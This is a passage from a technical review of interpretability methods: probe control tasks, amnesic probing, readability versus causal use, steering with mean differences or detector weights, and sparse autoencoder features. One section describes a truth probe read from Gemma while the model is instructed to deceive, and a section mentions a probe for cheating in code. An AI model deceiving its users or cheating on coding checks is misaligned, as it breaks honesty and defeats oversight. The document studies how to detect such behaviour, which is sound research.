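Finally, the probe may work out the property for itself. If an activation merely identifies a word, a flexible probe can learn from its training labels which words are nouns, even if the network makes no such distinction. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used for parts of speech, then trained a probe to predict the random tags from the same activations. The network can't have learned tags that the researchers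 had just invented, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. For the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, they obtained these results:

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
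| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but it was more selective on the second, with a selectivity of 31.4. The first layer may have given higher accuracy only because it makes words easier to identify.

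*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task is due only to the probe. Hewitt and Liang themselves point out that a probe must identify a word before it can give the word's random tag, and the information it uses to do this comes from the network. Low selectivity may therefore be due to a powerful probe, to activations that preserve word identity well, or to both. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. By this measure, a probe that has to memorise many words scores badly even if it is accurate.

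*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will restore the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore uses a control task, in which probes are trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. Their AUROC was higher by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random success above a random failure.

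Random tags don't catch every case in which a probe computes the answer itself. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested whether a language model represents the path it doesn't take in a symbolic environment. A probe could have succeeded by identifying the chosen path and inferring the other by elimination. When Sion redesigned the test to rule this out, accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

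A result from Zhang and colleagues may have a similar explanation. In Emu3, another model of text and images, a probe predicted with 90% accuracy whether a described walk ended ahead of or behind its starting point. Always guessing the more common answer would give 67%. The model answered at most 18% of the walk problems correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has the information but fails to use it. However, the probe was most accurate at the first layer, before the model had done much computation, so the probe may have been adding up the forward and backward steps itself.

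### Removing the information

Control tasks help to decide whether a successful prediction is due to the network or the probe. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the network *uses* the information a probe reads by removing that information and measuring how the network's behaviour changed. They fitted a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and fitted another probe to what was left, repeating this until no linear probe could beat guessing. They then passed the altered activations to the part of the network that predicts words. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

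The method was applied to BERT, a language model that represents each word with 768 numbers. Before any deletion, BERT's final layer predicted words with 94% accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | Word prediction after random deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
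| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can read where phrases start and end from BERT's representations, but deleting this information slightly improves BERT's word prediction. Deleting parts of speech does far more damage than deleting random directions, so BERT does seem to use them. The evidence that it uses grammatical relations is weaker, because removing them took 738 of the 768 directions, and deleting that many at random did almost as much damage.

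Elazar and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how well a probe read a property and how much removing it mattered. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a readable property can be unimportant.

Even that case depends on whether BERT could see the word it was predicting. When it could, the task was mostly to reproduce the word. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and deleting information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Random deletion lowered it by less than half a point in each case. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly at this layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may already have processed them at an earlier one.

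Repeated deletion is important because a single deletion can leave other copies of the information in place. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted only the direction that a probe had found, then fitted a new probe to the same activations. The new probe was as accurate as the old one in every case checked.

Whether a network appears to use information can also depend on which part of the network a researcher alters. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply nested a position was and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. Removing this information from the residual stream had almost no effect. But blocking the last attention layer from attending to the bracket that needed closing lowered accuracy on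 widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

Sharma and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks rely on attention to the right bracket and not on depth or distance. But when they altered the vectors that determine where attention goes, they found that depth and distance do help direct it. The networks had only two layers, so the experiment can't show how common this is in larger models.

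In larger models, the information a probe can read affects the output to varying degrees. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied directions that encode the relation between a concept and its parent category. Linear methods could recover the relation in all four models tested. Changing the representation along these directions influenced the predicted words fairly strongly in two Llama models, but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B.

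### Counting objects in an image

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes an activation vector, called a token, for each patch. It takes its answer from an additional summary token. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained probes on both kinds of token in a model that counts objects, and compared the results with the effects of copying tokens from one run to another.

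Researchers fine-tuned a 12-layer model on 1,000 synthetic images, each containing between one and ten black squares or rectangles that exactly filled patches of the grid. The model reached 100% accuracy on both training and test images. The simplest experiment used one image containing objects A and B and another containing only A. The researchers ran the model on both images, copied tokens from one run into the other at each layer in turn, and measured how far the score for "2" exceeded the score for "1".

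In the early layers, copying B's token into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying the blank patch into the two-object run changed it from 2 to 1. This is unsurprising, because it amounts to adding or removing an object. In the middle layers, copying A's token from the two-object run into the one-object run also changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. A is in both images, so copying its token should have made no difference if the token described only A. By that stage, A's token had evidently acquired some information about the rest of the image.

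The probes gave a very different picture of where the count was.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe reading the count from an object's token | Poor | Improving, but inaccurate | Above 90% |
| Effect of copying A's token | None | Changes the answer | None |
| Probe reading the count from the summary token | Poor | Above 90% | Above 90% |
| Effect of copying the summary token | None | None | Changes the answer |

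A researcher who relied on probes would look for the count in the object tokens of the final layers, where changing those tokens has no effect, and would overlook the middle layers, where changing them does. The probe can read the count from the summary token several layers before copying that token has any effect.

Huang and Chang offer a tentative explanation. In the middle layers, attention reads from the object tokens and writes to the summary token. A count copied into the summary token at this stage has little influence because attention keeps adding information from the image being processed. By the final layers, the summary token is complete, and attention no longer transfers the count from the object tokens. At the last layer, the model's design prevents the object tokens from influencing the answer, which comes only from the summary token. Just before that, attention could still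 have read the object tokens, so their lack of influence there is an empirical finding.

It is harder to explain how a token can change the answer when a probe can barely read the answer from it. Each object's token may carry a contribution to the count instead of the whole count. Huang and Chang's further tests fit this idea. They used one image of a rectangle and three squares and another of only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's token from the first image into the second raised the answer from 1 to 2 in some middle layers, and copying one square's token as well raised it to 3. Adding a second square's token never produced the correct total of 4.

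The probe also had to choose among ten counts, while copying a token only had to shift the answer between two. Suppose a token revealed only whether an image contained one object or more than one. With ten equally common counts, the best possible probe would recognise every image with one object and guess the same count for all the others. It would be right only 20% of the time, but copying the token could still change an answer from 1 to 2. The probe was also trained on at most 750 images, so a different probe, or one trained on more images, might have read the count better.

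Huang and Chang repeated the copying on 20 pairs of images and report that the pattern was general, though they don't say how often each effect occurred. They used only one trained copy of a small model and very simple images. The study shows that readability and influence can occur in different places, but it can't establish how often this happens in a large language model.

### The features behind a truth probe

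Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, instructed it to be deceptive, and recorded its activations just before it answered "True" or "False". The probe, a single direction w at layer 20, separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

To see what the probe relies on, they used an SAE with 16,384 features. Each feature has a direction d and an activation f, which measures how strongly it is present for a given input. They ranked the features in two ways:

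alignment with the probe = |w · d|

influence on the output = average of |∂M/∂f|, where M = score for "True" − score for "False".

The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Across the range tested, the overlap was between 11% and 14%, although chance alone would have produced almost none.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. They conclude that many of the features most closely aligned with the probe affect its reading but have little effect on the model's behaviour.

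Part of this difference comes from how the features were selected. Shared features had to rank highly for their influence on M, while probe-only features had to rank lower, and an answer flips exactly when M changes sign. The difference was also smaller in a stricter test, in which the researchers chose features using half the statements and removed them on the other half. In that test, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features.

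The alignment ranking is also weak because w · d ignores how active a feature is. A feature could point in exactly the same direction as the probe, but if it were never active on these statements, removing it would change nothing. Tiwari and colleagues therefore trained another selection method to reproduce the probe's actual scores from as few features as possible. This method accounts for activity and does not use the model's answers.

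| 16 features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best at reproducing the probe's scores | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most influential on the output, by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features that best reproduced the probe's scores flipped nearly three times as many answers as those most aligned with the probe, and selecting on the output can't explain this difference. It doesn't fully explain the success of the shared features either, because the gradient ranking did poorly on its own. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, which may be a poor guide to the effect of removing a feature completely.

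These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so this probe does read something that affects the model's behaviour. But the attempt to identify the important features from the probe's weights alone failed.

It is less clear that the features concern truth. In a test on 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" to 710. Removing the shared features changed 86 of these answers to "False" (12%), but only 4 of the other 90 to "True" (4%). Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features may therefore encode a tendency to say "True" rather than a judgement about the statement. Tiwari and colleagues likewise describe the effect as controlling the output, not restoring honesty.

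Most of the evidence concerns one layer of one model. In a test of the method on a different model, using a probe for cheating in computer code, the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing the selected features had almost no effect on the probe itself, so the method couldn't show what the probe was reading.

### Similar probes, different interventions

A successful probe may identify a good place to intervene in one model but not in another. Zhang and colleagues calculated the axis from the average image representation to the average text representation in each of several models. They then removed each activation's component along this axis while the model solved text-only problems.

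In Chameleon-7B, removing the axis at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the walk problems by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. A probe that used only an activation's position along the axis could distinguish the two kinds of problem perfectly at the same layer, so in this case the probe succeeded where an intervention also had an effect.

BAGEL, another model of text and images, has separate pathways for understanding images and generating them. In the understanding pathway, a probe restricted to the corresponding axis distinguished spatial from logical problems with 73% accuracy at layer 27. But removing the axis from layers 21 to 27 did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. Removing the 16 main directions of difference between text and images did more damage, but accuracy fell further on the logical problems (32 points) than on the spatial ones (20 points).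 Any spatial information along these directions seems to be mixed with information the model needs for other tasks.

The probe results did not predict this difference. The intervention failed in BAGEL, whose probe was 2.65 standard deviations more accurate than probes on random directions. Chameleon's probe beat random directions by at most about one standard deviation at and around layer 5. The two kinds of problem use such different vocabulary that almost any direction in Chameleon separates them to some extent.

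Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite mismatch. Removing the axis affected problems about coloured objects much more than removing any of 100 random directions did, but a probe on the axis distinguished walks from logical expressions with only 54% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. Removing the axis hardly affected the walk problems in this model, so the probe was testing for a distinction that had little to do with what the axis controlled. A researcher who used the probe to choose where to intervene would have rejected an axis with a strong effect on the coloured-object problems.

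## Why the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best for changing behaviour

Researchers can steer a model towards a concept by adding to its activations either a linear probe's weights or the mean difference between activations with and without the concept. These vectors can point in quite different directions because a probe's weights also cancel noise. Neither method accounts for how the later layers use the concept.

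### The weights that cancel noise

Suppose the activations h with and without a concept follow normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each component varies within a class and which components vary together. Up to a constant, the log-probability of h in a class with mean μ is −½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ). Subtracting this expression for one class from that for the other cancels the quadratic terms in h and leaves a weighted sum of the components, with weights

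w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀).

If the two classes are equally common, no detector of any kind is more accurate than one that compares this sum with a threshold. A small example shows what the inverse covariance does. Let an activation have two components,

x₁ = s + n + e₁

x₂ = n + e₂,

where s is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The disturbance n has variance 4 and affects both components, while e₁ and e₂ are separate noise terms with variance 0.1. The second component on its own carries no information about s, so the mean difference is (2, 0). Within each class, both components have variance 4.1 and their covariance is 4, which gives

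w ∝ (4.1, −4.0).

The detector gives x₂ almost as much weight as x₁ because x₂ measures n, which the detector can subtract from x₁. The best detector is right about 69% of the time with x₁ alone and about 99% with both components.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues made this point about brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). They call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the way the signal appears across the measurements a pattern. In one of their examples, the average readings for two mental states differ only in the first channel, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight. Someone who used these weights to locate the difference in the brain would therefore look in the wrong place.

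They also prove that a filter can be converted into a pattern by taking the covariance of each channel with the filter's output. For a single filter, the pattern is proportional to Σₕw, where Σₕ is the covariance of all the data, including variation due to s. In the two-component example, Σₕw is (5.1 × 4.1 − 4 × 4, 4 × 4.1 − 4.1 × 4) = (4.91, 0), which lies along x₁, as the mean difference does.

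Haufe and colleagues recommend filters for brain–computer interfaces, which need accurate readings, and patterns for a surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut. A pattern is the better guide for the surgeon, but it is only a set of observed covariances, so it may include a region whose signal the patient's abilities don't depend on.

Another reason not to steer with a detector's weights is that the resulting intervention depends on the units used to record the activations. Suppose we record x₂ in units one-tenth the size, so that its values become ten times as large. The same detector then has weights (4.1, −0.4) and makes the same decisions. But adding these weights to the rescaled activation lowers x₂ by only 0.04 in the original units, so the push is almost entirely along x₁. The mean difference represents the same displacement in either set of units.

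### What a push changes

Let f be the output of interest, such as the score a model gives to a word, and let g be the gradient of f with respect to the activation. For a small push of size α along v,

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α (v · g).

The gradient depends on the later layers and the current activation, not on the labelled examples used to find v. So whether the mean difference or the detector direction steers better depends on which parts of the activation the later layers use. The table gives the change in output for a push of length 1 in the two-component example.

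| Later layers read | Push along the mean difference | Push along the detector weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| x₂ | 0 | −0.70 |

The mean difference steers better if the later layers use only x₁, while the detector direction steers better if they use x₁ − x₂. Training may favour x₁ − x₂, because cancelling n helps a network that needs s just as it helps a probe, but it does not guarantee this. If the network uses x₁ + x₂ instead, steering along the detector direction has little effect because the changes to x₁ and x₂ almost cancel.

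The argument for the mean difference is that adding (2, 0) to an activation with s = −1 produces exactly the activation that the same noise would have given with s = +1. Adding it therefore has the same effect as changing the concept, whichever parts of the activation the later layers use. If they use only x₂, neither changing the concept nor adding (2, 0) affects the output. Pushing along the detector's direction does affect the output, but only because it changes x₂, which does not depend on the concept.

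This argument assumes that the two sets of examples differ only in s. If n also averaged +1 in examples with the concept and −1 in the others, the mean difference would be (4, 2), and steering with it would also change x₂. Using patterns instead of filters avoids noise cancellation but not confounding.

A filter can also mislead researchers who use the product v · g to test whether a network is sensitive to a concept. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) constructed a classifier whose output depends only on x₁ − x₂, and a concept that raises both components equally, so the concept has no effect on the output. The measured sensitivity was correctly zero when v was the mean difference, but it depended on the orientation of the noise when v was the weights of a linear classifier trained to detect the concept.

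They then tested image networks using artificial concepts, such as a timestamp printed on photographs of skin lesions. Because they could add or remove a concept, they could measure how it changed the activations. At all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the mean difference was closer to this change than the classifier weights were, although the weights separated the images better.

The choice of direction also affected attempts to stop a network from relying on the timestamp. Pahde and colleagues retrained a ResNet18 network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the chosen direction. Its accuracy on images with the timestamp rose from 54% to 73% when they used the mean difference, but to no more than 60% with any of four kinds of classifier weights. With the mean difference, accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%. On a second task, estimating age from X-rays of hands, three of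 the four kinds of classifier weights worked better than the mean difference, and the fourth did equally well.

### Scoring detection and steering separately

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering behaviour in two Gemma language models, using 500 concepts at each of four layers. They measured detection by AUROC. For steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a response that fails on any of them scores close to zero.

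| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe were equally good at detection, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high on steering. For SAE features, choosing better detectors raised the AUROC considerably but did not improve steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later steered much better with SAE features by selecting and labelling them differently, though prompting still worked better.

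Adding a vector scored low compared with prompting in every case, so the mean difference is only the better of two weak methods. The training examples may partly explain this. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contained a concept, while the Gemma model being steered wrote most or all of those that didn't. Authorship was therefore confounded with the concept, and the mean difference would include any difference in style between the two models. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in text written by language models.

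Researchers still build steering methods on probes. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a logistic probe and add its normalised weights to the activations. Across six models and six datasets, the probe averaged 86.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 82.7% for the mean difference. They acknowledge that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily give a reliable direction for intervention, so they also measure how much the direction changes when they leave out a fifth of the data. Stability is useful, but a stable direction can still have no effect on the later layers.

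The steering strength α is chosen so that the probe's score reaches a target. Adding αw, a multiple of the probe's direction w, to the model's activation h always raises the score w · h by α times the squared length of w. A higher probe score after steering is therefore no evidence that the model's behaviour has changed, so the output has to be checked as well.

### Between the detector and the mean difference

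AxBench compares two fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range between them, using the formula

v(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀),

where I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is the detector, and as λ grows it approaches the mean difference. In the two-component example, λ = 4.1 gives weights proportional to (8.2, −4.0) and an accuracy of about 82%. Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of τ, the average variance of a component within a class. They had fewer examples than components, so they couldn't estimate Σ well enough to compute the exact detector, and even the best probe needed some regularisation.

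They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and studied truthfulness and sentiment in most detail. For truthfulness, they measured how steering changed how much more probable a true answer was than the best false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a restaurant or shop review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the shift from negative words to positive ones.

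A direction could appear to steer well because it disturbs the model more, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same side effect. They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word probabilities with and without steering, which is zero if steering leaves them unchanged, on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. For each model and concept, they set the limit at the side effect of a fairly weak push along the mean difference, which ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats. The limit controls disturbance only on neutral text, so two directions with equal side effects there may disrupt the task to different degrees.

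In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best at λ between about τ and 3τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest much closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, giving 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the range of directions that steered best lay further towards the mean difference than the range that detected best. The two ranges overlapped in four of these cases and were separate in the other 55. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer towards true answers. The 60 results aren't independent, because they come from only three models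 and two datasets, but they make it unlikely that the separation is specific to one layer.

The position of the best steering direction was less consistent. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. But the detector used long extracts from the reviews, while the steering prompts contained only their first 24 words. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The best directions for detection and steering still differed in all six combinations.

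The third concept, "unknown", separated questions the model could answer in at least one of six attempts from those it couldn't. Steering towards "unknown" made the models reply "I don't know" more often. Among wrong answers that varied between attempts, the mean difference raised the rate of such replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so the two directions differed clearly only in Llama. The 59-of-60 result doesn't include this concept, which was steered at only one layer per model.

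A simple calculation explains most of the truthfulness and sentiment results. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that the output responds only to the part of a push along the mean difference, as it does in the two-component example when the later layers read x₁ alone. They used the angles between the directions, and the strength that the side-effect limit allowed for each, to predict how steering would vary with λ. Predictions and measurements correlated at 0.91 or higher in all six cases. The limit allowed the detector end of the range a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as the mean difference, so larger side effects can't explain its weak steering. The prediction was too low for intermediate directions in sentiment, where other parts of the push evidently affected the output too.

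In Gemma, the mean difference barely detected truthfulness (AUROC 0.60) or sentiment (AUROC 0.63), but it still steered both. This can happen whenever activations vary a lot along a direction for unrelated reasons. If n had a variance of 40 instead of 4 in the two-component example, x₁ alone would identify s only 56% of the time, but a push along x₁ would change the output as much as before.

### Predicting steering from the output side

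Since the effect of a push depends on the gradient, a measure of how the model turns activations into words should predict steering better than a measure of how well a concept can be read from them. Billa (2026) tests such a measure in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix, the output projection, to score every possible next word. Billa applies the same step to activations from earlier layers and records how often the correct word scores highest. This requires no training, so there is no probe that could learn the answer for itself.

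For the main test, Billa used five kinds of prompt (arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes and analogies) at each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, making 130 measurements. At each layer, Billa added a mean-difference vector for one answer and measured the change in that answer's probability. Both the alignment measure and the steering effect tend to rise with depth, which would make them correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. After controlling for layer, the correlation between them was 0.507. It was statistically significant for four of the five kinds of prompt when each was tested separately, but not for geography (0.372, p = 0.067). Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the 130 measurements provide less evidence than 130 independent ones would.

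The measure also predicted which concepts could be steered. Across 24 concepts with closely matched prompts, its highest value at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Without closely matched prompts, the correlation across concepts was only 0.18 and not significant.

Information that a probe could read often had no effect on the output. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a trained nonlinear probe recovered the correct answer more than 70% of the time for all five kinds of prompt. The output projection recovered none of the answers at this layer, and steering there had no effect. These measurements don't establish Billa's conclusion that the network encodes these concepts nonlinearly at that depth, because the output projection is only one linear map, and a linear probe trained on the same activations might have succeeded.

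Billa's explanation treats the rest of the network as if it passed the added vector unchanged to the output projection. This is reasonable near the last layer, where the gradient for a word is roughly that word's row of the projection matrix. When the vector is added at an earlier layer, later layers can transform it, so it may change behaviour even if it isn't aligned with the output at the layer where it is added. Billa steered refusals successfully from the middle layer of a small Llama model, and explained this by how well the activations there separated refusals from other responses, which is a measure of detection. The evidence for output alignment comes from tasks where the answer is a single next word, and it may not extend to behaviour over a whole response.

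## Sparse autoencoder features: what activates them and what they do

To fit a probe or compute a mean difference, a researcher has to choose a concept and collect labelled examples of it. An SAE finds its directions without labels, and researchers name them afterwards. The names usually describe the text on which a feature is active, though they can read like descriptions of what the network is doing.

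### How features get their directions and names

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a list of feature activations z from a network's activation h, and the decoder builds an approximation ĥ from z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The list z is much longer than h, but the function σ and the training keep most of its entries at zero. For Gemma-2-9B, h has 3,584 numbers and a widely used SAE has 16,384 features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives a common form of the training loss:

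L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σ |zᵢ|, summed over the features i.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and β sets the balance between them. Some SAEs instead keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, because the encoder is a detector. To steer with a feature, researchers usually add its decoder direction.

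To name a feature, researchers usually show another language model the passages that activate it most strongly and ask what they have in common. As with a probe, this process doesn't use the network's output, so the name is a claim about which properties of the input the feature predicts. It doesn't show whether the feature has a matching effect on the output.

### Features of the data and features of the model

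An SAE can find structure in the activations that plays no part in the network's computation. Suppose a network receives two numbers that, as a pair, always lie on a curve, but processes each one separately. An SAE with enough features could divide the curve into short segments and assign a feature to each, although the network does not use the relationship between the numbers.

Even when the network does use the information, an SAE may divide it up differently. Suppose a layer represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, each as the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, where all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. An SAE with four features could learn the two colours and two shapes, or the four combinations. Both dictionaries can reconstruct every object exactly. With decoder directions of length 1, the colour-and-shape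 dictionary needs two activations of 1, so its penalty is 2β, while the dictionary of combinations needs one activation of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41β. Training therefore favours "red square" over "red" and "square", even if the later layers use only the colour. With many colours and shapes, the SAE might not have enough features for every combination, so it won't always merge colour and shape.

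One reply is that interventions can distinguish the two kinds of feature. Pushing an activation along a direction that no later layer uses has no effect on the output, so this test would show that later layers don't use the segments of the curve. Interventions can also help with the coloured shapes, but a single test is misleading. Removing the "red square" feature when the input is a red square changes the network's answer, which seems to confirm that the feature is correctly named. An experimenter would learn that the shape doesn't matter only by also removing "red circle" when the input is a red circle and finding the same change. The experimenter could then merge the two features, as causal feature learning merges observational classes with the same effect.

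Testing SAE features by steering with them or removing them has limits. A direction that only partly overlaps with the one the network uses still has an effect. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, and the output responds only to the network's direction, a small push along the SAE's direction has 80% of the effect of an equal push along the network's. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the SAE found the direction the network uses. When a feature is removed, it is often unclear what the network should do, so there may be nothing to check the result against. Testing can also eliminate bad candidates but can't supply features the SAE missed. If researchers use the later layers to correct the list of features, they are accepting that the activations alone weren't enough to identify them.

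In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general result of this kind. Let F(h) be the output that the later layers compute from h, and let h₁ be one of the activations that occur on natural text. Choose a vector ζ at right angles to every difference between such activations, and define

F′(h) = F(h) + ζ · (h − h₁).

F′ equals F on every activation that occurs, so no correlation, probe weight or other observational score can distinguish them. But the effect of adding a vector u differs between F and F′ by ζ · u, which can be any number if u has any component outside the directions in which natural activations vary. In that case, observation alone can't determine even the sign of the effect. How often this applies depends on how many directions natural activations vary in. In their experiments, almost all of a typical steering push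 lay outside the observed directions, but each test group contained at most eleven prompts, and a larger sample would cover more directions.

### "Reasoning" features that respond to words

Several research groups have looked for reasoning features by comparing activations on written reasoning with activations on other text. Written reasoning contains many words such as "wait" and "therefore", so this comparison would also pick out features that detect those words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish reasoning features from word detectors in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features whose peak activation differed most between reasoning and ordinary web text.

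Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or phrases into the ordinary text. In the 14 main combinations, this significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90 of the 100 features. The threshold was low, at 0.2 standard deviations, and they counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. At a stricter threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, 23 to 66 features responded.

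They used Gemini 3 Pro to test 248 of the remaining features. Gemini guessed what each feature detected, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. The non-reasoning text had to reach at least half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning, and the paraphrases had to stay below a twentieth of it. After up to ten rounds per feature, none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test is very demanding, and a detector of almost any broad concept might fail it after ten rounds of searching for counterexamples. The insertion results are easier to interpret because they show that adding a few words is often enough to activate a feature.

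Both tests change the text and measure the feature, so they show what activates it but not what it does. A feature that detects "wait" could still contribute to reasoning if it makes the model write "wait" and then check its work. Ma and colleagues tested this only on a small scale, by amplifying three features in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or harmful, though two of the three drops are large. But the amplification was twice each feature's highest activation, so it may simply have disrupted the model.

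They also explain why an SAE might represent a word rather than a more complex pattern. In their simplified model, an activation on reasoning text is the sum of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies between passages and is spread over many directions. If the SAE's decoder directions match these directions exactly, and λ is the weight of the activity penalty, the best feature activations shrink each component towards zero by λ/2 and drop any component smaller than that. Suppose λ is 0.4, the cue has size 1, and the varying part has the same average energy (squared length) spread evenly over 100 directions. Each of those 100 components has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is half the threshold of 0.2. The SAE keeps 80% of the cue's size but only about 1% of the varying part's energy. Sparsity could therefore favour the cue, although a trained SAE might learn directions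 for common combinations and retain more of the varying part.

### A name that does not describe steering

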